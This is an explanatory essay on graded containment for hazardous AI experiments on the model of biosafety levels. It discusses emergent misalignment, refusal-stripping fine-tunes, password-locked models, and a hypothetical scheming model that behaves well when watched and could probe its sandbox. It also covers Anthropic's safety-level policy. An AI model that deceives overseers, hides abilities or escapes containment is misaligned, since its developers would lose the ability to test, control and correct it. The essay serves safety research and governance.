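# Graded containment for hazardous AI experiments, on the model of biosafety levels

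## What makes an AI experiment hazardous

Graded containment is a proposal to run dangerous AI safety research roughly the way microbiologists run research on dangerous germs. Microbiologists work under four biosafety levels, each a fixed set of practices, equipment and building design, with stricter sets for more dangerous work. Graded containment would similarly tighten the limits on networks, copying, computing power and staff as an experiment gets more hazardous.

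In a hazardous AI experiment, researchers deliberately bring out or create a dangerous ability or disposition in a model, such as skill at hacking or a tendency to deceive its developers, so that they can study it. This is why some safety research needs containment, even though most of it tries to make models better behaved.

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes the models "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the models remotely.

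Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. It costs far less than building a model from scratch, and it can undo earlier training, including the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Elicitation means prompting, training or equipping a model to bring out its full abilities, including harmful ones. This takes effort because models often have abilities nobody has noticed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing for dangerous abilities, gives the example of GPT-3, which had been around for many months before researchers showed that having it write out its reasoning made it much better at some tasks.

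### Why researchers make models worse

One reason to build a dangerous model is to find out how much harm it could do. Developers used to estimate the danger of an open-weight model by checking how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a determined attacker will first fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. So a developer who wants to know how dangerous the attacker's version would be has to build it.

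The other reason has to do with deception. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research proposal from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, begins with the complaint that there was almost no strong evidence about the most worrying kind of misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend), where the model tricks the people training it. The problem with waiting for such a model to turn up is that a model good at deceiving will also deceive whoever checks. If researchers build in the deception themselves, they know it is there and can test whether a detection method catches it or a training method removes it.

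Such a deliberately faulty model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Researchers dispute how far findings from model organisms apply to models whose faults arise unintentionally. A forum post, *Three types of model organism*, sorts model organisms by purpose.

A worst-case model organism is a model built to be as hard as possible for a safety technique to handle. For example, a password-locked model hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If an elicitation technique can reveal the ability without the password, it should also work on models that hide their abilities less thoroughly. This follows only if the organism is harder than the real case, and one commenter called relying on that hope a bad security mindset.

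To create a natural model organism, researchers make one plausible change to a realistic training process, such as using a bad dataset, and observe the result. They create a constructed model organism by training directly for the property they want to study, in a way no developer would train a product. For example, they might give a model an explicit written specification to scheme.

Worst-case and constructed organisms are hard to distinguish, since both involve optimising directly for bad behaviour. The reply in the comments was that worst-case organisms are meant for testing techniques, while constructed ones are meant to teach researchers how a model with a given property would behave. Natural organisms complicate containment because their makers may not know what they are making.

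### Three ways to do harm

The model might act on the outside world during the experiment. In one test before GPT-4's release, evaluators had it write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. That test did little harm, if any. But *Model evaluation for extreme risks* notes that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model doing so.

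Someone might also steal or misuse the model. The thief could be an outsider, such as a foreign government, or a member of staff. How much this matters depends partly on how the researchers made the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* distinguishes between using an off-the-shelf method to produce a dangerous ability and inventing a new method. It compares inventing a new method to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new and sometimes dangerous properties. It suggests that work on new methods may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

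Finally, the findings might help others produce the same dangerous ability. A dataset for testing the ability can also be used to train a model to have it, and an elicitation technique works for anyone with a similar model. Even a result without the method can help, because it shows that the ability can be produced. The paper compares this to the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s, some have said, was that it was possible.

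These hazards need different barriers. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a model's actions, helps keep the model from acting outside it but does not stop an employee from copying the weights. Guarding the weights does not contain a recipe published in a paper. Unlike the other two hazards, a recipe cannot be shut down once it is published.

### Three options

Given all this, researchers can do one of three things with a proposed experiment:

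- Full inquiry: run it wherever it is most informative, under ordinary security, and publish the results.
- Contained inquiry: run it only at a containment level matched to its hazard, where a containment level is a fixed bundle of barriers, practices and staff rules.
- Abstention: decide not to run it at all.

An early forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, raised the choice in nearly these terms. It asked whether anyone should do this research and, if so, what precautions they would need. It also asked how researchers would otherwise test their solutions before the first time those solutions have to work. The post suggested, for example, limiting experiments to very simple systems, and raised the concern that code posted online would end up in the training data of later models.

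*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepts that training a harmful model can yield useful insights, but warns that researchers might uncover abilities much more dangerous than they expected. It holds that the work may be prudent, but only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information.

One commenter on the forum post replied that all technology is gain-of-function research on matter, so what counts is how dangerous the gained function is. This seems right, and it suggests that a single answer for every experiment probably won't work. The following four cases differ greatly in what the researchers gain and in what could go wrong.

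### The small misaligned model

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained unlabelled security holes. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested that a user tired of her husband bake him muffins with antifreeze. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Betley called the discovery "totally accidental". The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, and it is a standard example of a natural model organism.

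Follow-up work soon produced a stronger effect in smaller models. Quanta Magazine reported that a group at Imperial College London got misalignment rates of about 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the same kinds of data on a model with only 3 billion parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards. They asked each version 168 questions outside the training topics, eight times each, and 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned.

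In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, only two showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most affected runs, stopping training early avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the training was meant to teach.

Differences in training data are probably part of the reason a 3-billion-parameter model can be badly misaligned in one study while much larger models are fine in another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of their training data the same and changed only its format. Code produced about half as much misalignment as advice across the models and datasets they compared. Insecure code may therefore just be a weak way to cause misalignment.

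Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that reported rates of misalignment depend on the questions, which AI model grades the answers and where the researchers set the cutoff. They tested eight open-weight models with 13 training sets and found that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways. A figure like 30% is therefore a rough sign that something went wrong, but a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

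Researchers also disagree about whether the damage is easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred harmless training examples brought a misaligned model back to normal. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that such fixes can hide the problem. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour passed the standard tests, yet still misbehaved when a question contained cues from the original training, such as a request to format the answer as Python code. Mixing the good and bad data gave a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 90% insecure code misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test and 25% of the time with the coding cue.

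Researchers have mostly treated this as a case for full inquiry. Li and colleagues, for example, put their misaligned models on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. This looks defensible because the training makes a model nastier but not more capable, so it has little power to act on the world, and nobody needs to steal a model that is free. The main hazard is the recipe. People who want to corrupt a model now know that a few thousand bad answers can do it and that the damage can survive a standard safety check, but the people defending models need to know this too.

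### The worst-case fine-tune

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of a model called gpt-oss. Before the release, OpenAI trained private versions to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious parties can modify the model once the weights are public, so a serious risk assessment should cover the modifications they could feasibly make.

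Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They first used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and it stayed about as capable as before.

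For biology, they then gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.

The biology training worked, though less well than one might fear. On a test of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights were not public, by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the rest.

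The hacking training had little effect. Any gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model Wallace and colleagues tried scored 0% without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which more hacking practice does not fix.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, unavailable to them otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. Other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, so the company judged that releasing it added little risk. If anything, this comparison overstated the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same malicious training. But they admit that their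 datasets were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have drawn more capability from the model.

Outsiders also can't easily check the conclusion. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so readers can see the scores without knowing which score would have stopped the release.

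The main hazard in this case is theft or misuse. The fine-tuned weights are ready to use, so a thief would get for free what the imagined attacker pays millions for. OpenAI kept the weights private and described its method only at a high level, which also limits what others can learn about the recipe. The risk of the model acting outside the experiment seems to have been a lesser concern, at least with a model this weak at hacking. The model had web access during its hacking training, and the website blocks that Wallace and colleagues describe were meant to stop it from looking up the solutions.

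### The cyber test with safeguards off

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its best model can hack. If the model refuses, or a filter blocks its answers, the test measures the safeguards rather than the model's ability. Testers therefore remove the safeguards, often by using a "helpful-only" model. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the later training data, then rewarding the model for answering every question. The resulting model was not generally malicious, but it did give harmful answers in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

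The testers then give the model a terminal, hacking tools and a target. The target is usually a cyber range, a simulated network that takes many steps to break into. When every model scores 0%, as in the gpt-oss study, there is little risk of an attack spreading beyond the simulation. With a model that succeeds, outside action becomes the main hazard, because the testers have told a capable model to attack, and the skills that work on a simulated company's network also work on a real one. A mistake in the network settings would be enough to expose real systems to the attack, even if the model has no bad intentions.

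### The large scheming model

The last case is hypothetical. Researchers take a model as capable as the best available and train it to deceive its developers by behaving well whenever it thinks they are watching and pursuing some other goal when it thinks they are not.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes working towards something like this by demonstrating each ingredient separately (a misaligned goal, deception, awareness of its own situation) and then combining them. In one suggested experiment, researchers instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them, while training rewards it for being helpful and honest. Each conversation is labeled as training or deployment, and the model gets a private scratchpad that its grader never sees. After training, the researchers switch the label to deployment and check whether the model starts telling users that the AI hates them. If it does,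 they repeat the experiment with less help, until the model has to work out for itself whether it is in training.

A small model would be much safer to experiment on, but it might not show everything a large one would. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, and a method that detects a small model's clumsy deception may not detect the more skillful deception of a larger one.

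All three hazards are serious here, since the weights would be worth stealing and the training method worth copying. Outside action is the most serious, and it is worse than in the cyber test. A hacking model in a cyber range attacks the target its testers chose, but a scheming model could attack the containment itself. If it is good at recognizing tests, it could behave perfectly until it found a way out.

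## What biosafety levels grade and how

The four biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a laboratory manual published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). The first edition came out in 1984 and the current one, the sixth, in 2020.

The manual is meant as advice, not regulation, although its editors know that some people use it as regulation. Because no document could list every combination of risk and precaution, they make risk assessment its core principle. A laboratory starts with the standard precautions for a level and adds to them if its own assessment shows that more are needed.

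Each level builds on the one below. The University of North Carolina's version of the same guidance, its *Biological Safety Manual*, divides physical barriers into primary barriers at the hazard, such as a sealed centrifuge cup, and secondary barriers that are part of the building, such as an airlock. The university nevertheless considers strict laboratory technique the most important element of containment.

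### The four levels

BSL-1 is for well-understood microbes that don't consistently make healthy adults ill, such as the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. According to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*, staff usually work on open benches, and the laboratory needs no special containment equipment or separation from the rest of the building. Staff still need training in the procedures and a scientist to supervise them.

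BSL-2 is for agents, such as hepatitis B virus, that cause disease of varying severity and usually infect people through the mouth, a cut or a splash to the eyes. *Biosafety Level 2 Criteria*, a summary based on the manual's 2009 edition, lists three differences from BSL-1. Staff have specific training in handling pathogens, the laboratory restricts access during the work, and staff do anything likely to create splashes or aerosols (fine airborne droplets) inside a biological safety cabinet or similar equipment. The cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that keeps contaminated air away from the worker. The laboratory also needs a way to sterilise its waste, typically an autoclave, which uses pressurised steam.

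BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Staff decontaminate all waste and, according to Florida State University's *BSL-3 Criteria*, handle infectious material only in cabinets or with other suitable protection. The building matters much more than at lower levels, because its ventilation draws air from the corridors into the laboratory so that an aerosol released inside doesn't drift out.

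BSL-4 is for life-threatening agents that usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. A chart from North Dakota State University (NDSU), also based on the 2009 edition, lists the added requirements. Staff change clothes before entering, shower on the way out and decontaminate everything that leaves. They either use a fully sealed cabinet or wear a full-body suit with its own air supply, kept at a higher pressure than the room so air would flow out through any tear. The laboratory occupies a separate building or an isolated zone, with its own air supply, exhaust and decontamination systems.

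### Why a risk group is not a biosafety level

Microbiologists also sort organisms into four risk groups, which are often confused with the biosafety levels because the numbers match. A risk group describes the organism. Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* reproduces the NIH definitions, which depend on how serious the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. Risk Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable, and Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment.

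A biosafety level describes the combination of an agent, what people do to it, and how well they do it. UNC warns that work with a Risk Group 3 agent does not automatically belong in a BSL-3 laboratory.

Many laboratories have inferred the biosafety level directly from the organism's risk group anyway. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* reports that, traditionally, a Risk Group 2 organism automatically called for BSL-2, however staff handled it, and that the field is moving away from this approach. The World Health Organization has gone further in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory biosafety manual*, which sets core requirements for every laboratory and adds measures according to the assessed risk. This is some evidence against copying the fixed levels too closely for AI experiments, since microbiologists themselves have found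 them a bit crude.

### How the risk assessment works

The current manual describes the assessment as a six-step cycle. Staff identify the hazards of the agent, then the hazards of the procedure, and then choose a level and any extra precautions. They review these choices with a biosafety professional before starting. They then check staff skills and the condition of the equipment, and revisit the assessment regularly.

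CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2009 edition, explains how staff assess an agent's hazards. They consider how readily it infects people, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. They also consider how it spreads, how many particles it takes to infect someone and how long it survives outside a host.

The main worry about a procedure is aerosols. Needle injuries, splashes, animal bites and swallowing are easy to notice, but together they account for less than 20% of reported laboratory infections. Investigators think aerosols probably cause many of the others, often in workers whose only known risk was being near the work. Blenders, centrifuges and even pipettes produce invisible aerosols.

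Risk depends heavily on technique. A sonic homogeniser breaks up cells with sound, and a hurried worker may run it so that it mixes in a lot of air. Experiments found about 200 times as much aerosol at maximum aeration as at minimum. Two people can therefore follow the same protocol with the same microbe and run very different risks, so the assessment has to include the staff.

If staff underestimate the risk, people can get infected. If they overestimate it, the laboratory pays for safeguards that add little safety, and CDC warns that staff may bypass them because of the unnecessary burden. When information is missing, CDC thinks it prudent to consider extra safeguards until more data are available.

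*Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, is in Risk Group 3 on the NIH list in Weizmann Institute's *Risk Group 3 (RG3) Agents* (2019). But one laboratory's training document, *Safety Training for Biological Threat Agents* (2021), assigns it two biosafety levels: BSL-2 for clinical specimens, such as a patient's blood, and BSL-3 for isolates, which are bacteria separated out and grown.

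Growing the bacterium requires a higher biosafety level than testing a blood sample for antibodies, even though the risk group is the same. The bacterium is equally dangerous in both cases. CDC estimates that about ten inhaled particles can cause an infection, and the bacterium can survive in the air. But a technician testing a blood sample handles relatively few bacteria and has little reason to send them into the air. Growing the bacterium produces vast numbers of them, and a spill or careless mixing could then expose everyone in the room.

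The same distinction between agent and procedure applies to AI. Giving a model a terminal, a target and no safeguards is far more dangerous than having the same model answer written questions about hacking. A containment scheme that graded only models would give both experiments the same grade.

### Where matching containment to risk came from

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species into one molecule, known as recombinant DNA, and to have bacteria copy it. Nobody knew whether this could create a dangerous organism. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists to pause some of the work, and in February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end the pause.

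*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, on two principles. Researchers should treat containment as an essential part of the experimental design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and colleagues admitted that the risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted protection to start stricter and change as knowledge improved.

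Before Asilomar, the booklet *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* had sorted microbes and laboratory work into four classes by hazard. The fourth edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* credits the booklet with providing the basic format for the manual's earlier editions. Asilomar applied the same approach to organisms that didn't exist yet, which makes it a closer precedent for hazardous AI experiments than the ordinary handling of tuberculosis.

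Berg and colleagues described two kinds of barrier. One was physical containment, which includes measures such as hoods, restricted access and filtered air. They set out four grades of it, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. The minimal grade involved little more than lab coats, prompt disinfection and no eating or smoking at the bench, while the high grade required airlocks, showers and treated exhaust air.

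Biological containment means choosing an organism that can't survive outside the laboratory. The researcher puts the new DNA into a weakened host bacterium. The vector, the small piece of DNA or virus that carries the new DNA into the host, should also be unable to spread to other organisms. If the bacterium escapes down a drain, it dies without passing on the new DNA.

Berg and colleagues considered these biological barriers the most significant way to limit spread and physical containment an extra layer. They expected special strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The two kinds of barrier could partly substitute for each other, so a laboratory with a demonstrably weaker host might need less elaborate physical containment. But researchers had to test a "disarmed" host rigorously before relying on it.

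Berg and colleagues then matched barriers to experiments. Combining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only minimal containment. Combining DNA from species that don't normally exchange it needed at least the low-risk grade. Random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds might contain hidden viruses, so researchers had to use weakened hosts in a moderate-risk laboratory. Once they had characterised a piece and found it harmless, they could move it to a lower grade. The group wanted to defer a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any containment then available.

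NIH turned this into the *NIH Guidelines*, first published in 1976. They graded physical containment from P1 to P4, the forerunners of today's biosafety levels, and graded biological containment separately. The stricter grade of biological containment requires the developers of a weakened host to show that the recombinant DNA has less than a one in 100 million chance of escaping under specified conditions. CDC notes that the guidelines are binding on any institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research, while the biosafety manual is not.

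The closest AI counterpart to a weakened host is a model too weak to do much harm wherever it ends up. The small misaligned model roughly fits. But unlike a weakened bacterium, which dies outside the laboratory, a small model can be run and trained further by anyone who has its weights.

### What the scheme presupposes

Biosafety levels mainly grade the danger of accidental exposure and release. UNC places theft and deliberate misuse in a related field, biosecurity, which covers valuable information as well as organisms. Of the three hazards of an AI experiment, only the model acting on the outside world corresponds closely to what biosafety levels grade. The other two, stolen weights and published recipes, correspond to biosecurity problems.

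This limits the analogy for two of the four test cases, because the main hazard is the recipe for the small misaligned model and theft for the worst-case fine-tune. UNC holds that successful containment has to address both fields, so this is a reason to add to the biosafety model, not to abandon it. But even for accidental release, the biosafety model depends on several assumptions that AI experiments may not satisfy.

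A laboratory that wants to work with tuberculosis can look up its hazards and the recommended precautions in the manual. This is harder with altered organisms. CDC reports that several research teams saw unexpected increases in virulence after engineering a microbe. Sometimes staff don't know that an agent is there. In one case, several people caught a virus from laboratory mice that had been injected with infected tumour cells.

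The small misaligned model is now fairly well known, since several groups have reproduced the effect. It was not well known when Betley and colleagues found it by accident, and it's hard to imagine a risk assessment flagging their training data beforehand. The assumption also holds reasonably well for the worst-case fine-tune, because OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with similar models that were already public.

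Testers run the cyber test to find out how dangerous the model is, but they need to know that already to choose the containment level. For the large scheming model, they have no established record to consult.

Microbiologists sensibly start with high containment when an agent's risk is unknown. The NDSU chart assigns BSL-4 to relatives of BSL-4 agents whose risk of transmission is unknown, and keeps very close relatives there until data justify a change. The equivalent for AI would be to run the first cyber tests of a new model under stricter containment than the previous model needed, then relax it if the results allow. This works for an ability that shows up in tests, but less well for a disposition that the model might hide.

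Biosafety levels assume that routes of infection can be measured. Microbes reach people by a few routes, and scientists can sometimes estimate the dose needed along each. Testers can similarly list a sandbox's network connections, so the assumption mostly holds for the worst-case fine-tune and the cyber test, provided the list is complete and the settings are right. It also holds for the small misaligned model, but this helps little because researchers have deliberately published such models and the recipe spreads through papers. It fails for the large scheming model, which might look for a route that nobody listed, such as persuading a member of staff to help.

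No test case has a good equivalent of an infective dose. Inhaling fewer particles of a microbe makes infection less likely, so reducing exposure reduces risk. But one complete stolen copy of a model's weights is enough to run the model and make any number of further copies.

CDC and NIH could draw on decades of reported laboratory infections, including the 4,079 between 1930 and 1978 that appear in St. Norbert College's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. But CDC points out that reports seldom give rates, so a microbe with many reported infections might be especially dangerous or just widely used in laboratories. It adds that a lack of reports doesn't show that the risk is low.

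None of the four test cases has a comparable record. Researchers have trained small misaligned models many times, but a lack of reported accidents would be only weak evidence of safety, for the reason CDC gives. Worst-case fine-tuning is rarer and happens mostly in private. Cyber tests seem most likely to produce a useful record, because a break-in to a real system can leave logs and give the owner a reason to complain. The record for the large scheming model could be missing the worst accidents because the model concealed them.

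Microbes evolve and can become resistant to drugs, but they don't plan. They don't study the laboratory or behave differently during inspections, so a filter that stops a bacterium in today's test will probably stop the same bacterium tomorrow unless the filter fails.

This assumption holds for the small misaligned model, which gives alarming answers but shows little sign of pursuing a plan. Tests of that model can still mislead, since Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that appeared only with certain cues, but a model can behave this way without a strategy. The assumption also holds well enough for the gpt-oss fine-tune, which managed its time badly and often gave up early. It might not hold for a stronger model given the same training.

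The assumption starts to fail in the cyber test. The model has to plan its attack on the target, and if the sandbox blocks it from reaching its goal, the plan can come to include getting around the sandbox, even if the model isn't hostile towards its testers.

The large scheming model is designed to violate this assumption, which weakens biological containment most. Berg and colleagues let researchers rely on a disarmed host only after rigorous testing, and a bacterium cannot fake the results. A scheming model that recognises tests could appear disarmed throughout testing, so its containment would have to hold even if the model is more capable and more hostile than any test has shown.

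## AI Safety Levels and other tiers now in use

Several organisations already use tiers to manage dangerous AI models, and one developer took the idea from biosafety levels. Nobody designed these tiers for hazardous AI experiments, though, and they grade different things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grade models by what they can do. The research organisation RAND grades the security around a model's weights, and the UK AI Security Institute grades the computing environment where a test runs. A proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels would grade biological data from which a model could learn dangerous skills.

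A biosafety level depends on both the microbe and what people do with it. The AI schemes mostly leave out the second part.

### Anthropic's original levels

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and described them as "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels. The policy addressed catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

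ASL-1 was for models that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. For example, a model might give information about bioweapons that a search engine wouldn't, but too unreliably to be of much use. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its current model, at this level.

ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could complete half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying themselves without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write tests for it before training an ASL-3 model.

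A model also counted as ASL-3 if someone could give it these abilities with extra work that cost less than 1% as much as its original training. The grade therefore depended partly on the abilities a model could be given. OpenAI later built its worst-case fine-tune for the same reason.

Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures dealt with the risks of merely having the model, which might escape during internal use or be stolen. Deployment measures dealt with the risks of people, including the company's own staff, using it.

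At ASL-3, containment meant security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers probably couldn't steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic would also restrict which staff knew its training techniques, which gives some protection against leaks of those techniques. Deployment at ASL-3 meant automated detection of misuse, controls on internal use, and a period in which experts tried hard to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

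The policy required Anthropic to have the containment measures in place before training an ASL-3 model, and the deployment measures in place before releasing it. Anthropic also promised to pause training if a model's abilities were about to exceed what its containment could handle. These containment requirements are the part of the policy closest to graded containment, since many hazardous experiments use models that nobody intends to release.

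Anthropic also pointed out a weakness in the analogy. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for models that nobody had built.

In a footnote, Anthropic explained that "ASL-3" mainly referred to a set of safeguards, as "BSL-3" does, but that it was also convenient to call a model an "ASL-3 model". A model's abilities determined its level, so in practice ASLs worked more like microbiologists' risk groups than their biosafety levels. An ASL-2 model required ASL-2 safeguards whether staff were using it to draft emails or training it to deceive them.

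### How ASL-3 came into force

In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term "ASL" to safeguards and began calling the abilities that trigger them "Capability Thresholds", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks.

By the following spring, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a Security Standard for protecting the weights and a Deployment Standard for controlling use, and a threshold could trigger one without the other. A model that could help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon needed both standards at ASL-3. One that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher needed ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing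 its own aims.

The 2024 revision also came close to setting a rule for experiments. A model on general release had to withstand intensive attempts to misuse it, but for internal use, safety testing and trusted users, Anthropic would accept access controls and monitoring instead. This makes sense, since testers often need a model that doesn't refuse. But the rule depends on who is using the model, not what they do with it, so the same provision covers a tester who asks it questions and one who trains it to lie.

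Any scheme like this also depends on good elicitation. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that some of its first-year tests lacked basic techniques such as having the model write out its reasoning, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low. A developer has to draw out a model's dangerous abilities to grade it, so the first hazardous experiment on a new model happens before anyone knows the model's level.

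ASL-3 came into force in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold for biological and similar weapons, but it couldn't rule this out. Its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Microbiologists follow much the same rule when they start work on an unfamiliar agent at a high biosafety level.

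Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a state. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights.

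That may be reasonable for a product with millions of users, but it is much less convincing for a hazardous experiment. A worst-case fine-tune no longer refuses requests, so an employee with access doesn't need a jailbreak, and the few people who could steal it are the ones working on it.

### What version 3 kept and dropped

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the changes in detail. They count 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, so the rewrite mattered beyond Anthropic.

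The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them. It dropped the higher ASLs and the commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. At ASL-4, the old policy had required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. The new policy instead recommends that level of security for the whole industry.

Anthropic replaced these with a Risk Report and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the Risk Report, issued every three to six months, Anthropic explains why it thinks the risks of its models are justified. The Roadmap lists public but non-binding goals.

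The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. The February text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive making the same point, saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

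Williams and Freund report a second reason. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Researchers who grade their own experiments would have the same incentive to grade them low.

An appendix called "Notes on ASLs" explains how Anthropic's thinking about levels has changed. The company still uses "ASL" for its current safeguards. But for future abilities it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should cover. For instance, a developer might have to argue that even a well-funded team couldn't cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, but the policy wouldn't specify how to prevent it.

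Critics mostly objected to the broken commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving a personal defense of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed itself irrevocably.

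Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the rewrite at first, then became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it won't fulfill. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

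For hazardous experiments, losing the graded levels probably matters as much as losing the pause. AI researchers can't look up what ASL-4 requires the way microbiologists can look up BSL-4. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had never clearly defined ASL-4, so the loss is smaller than it seems.

Arguments also have an advantage over lists, because they can take into account details of an experiment that a list attached to a model's abilities leaves out. The US biosafety manual combines the two, since a laboratory starts from a fixed list and adds to it after assessing the risk. A developer that has only the argument has no agreed starting point, and Anthropic itself admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good safety argument.

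### The version now in force

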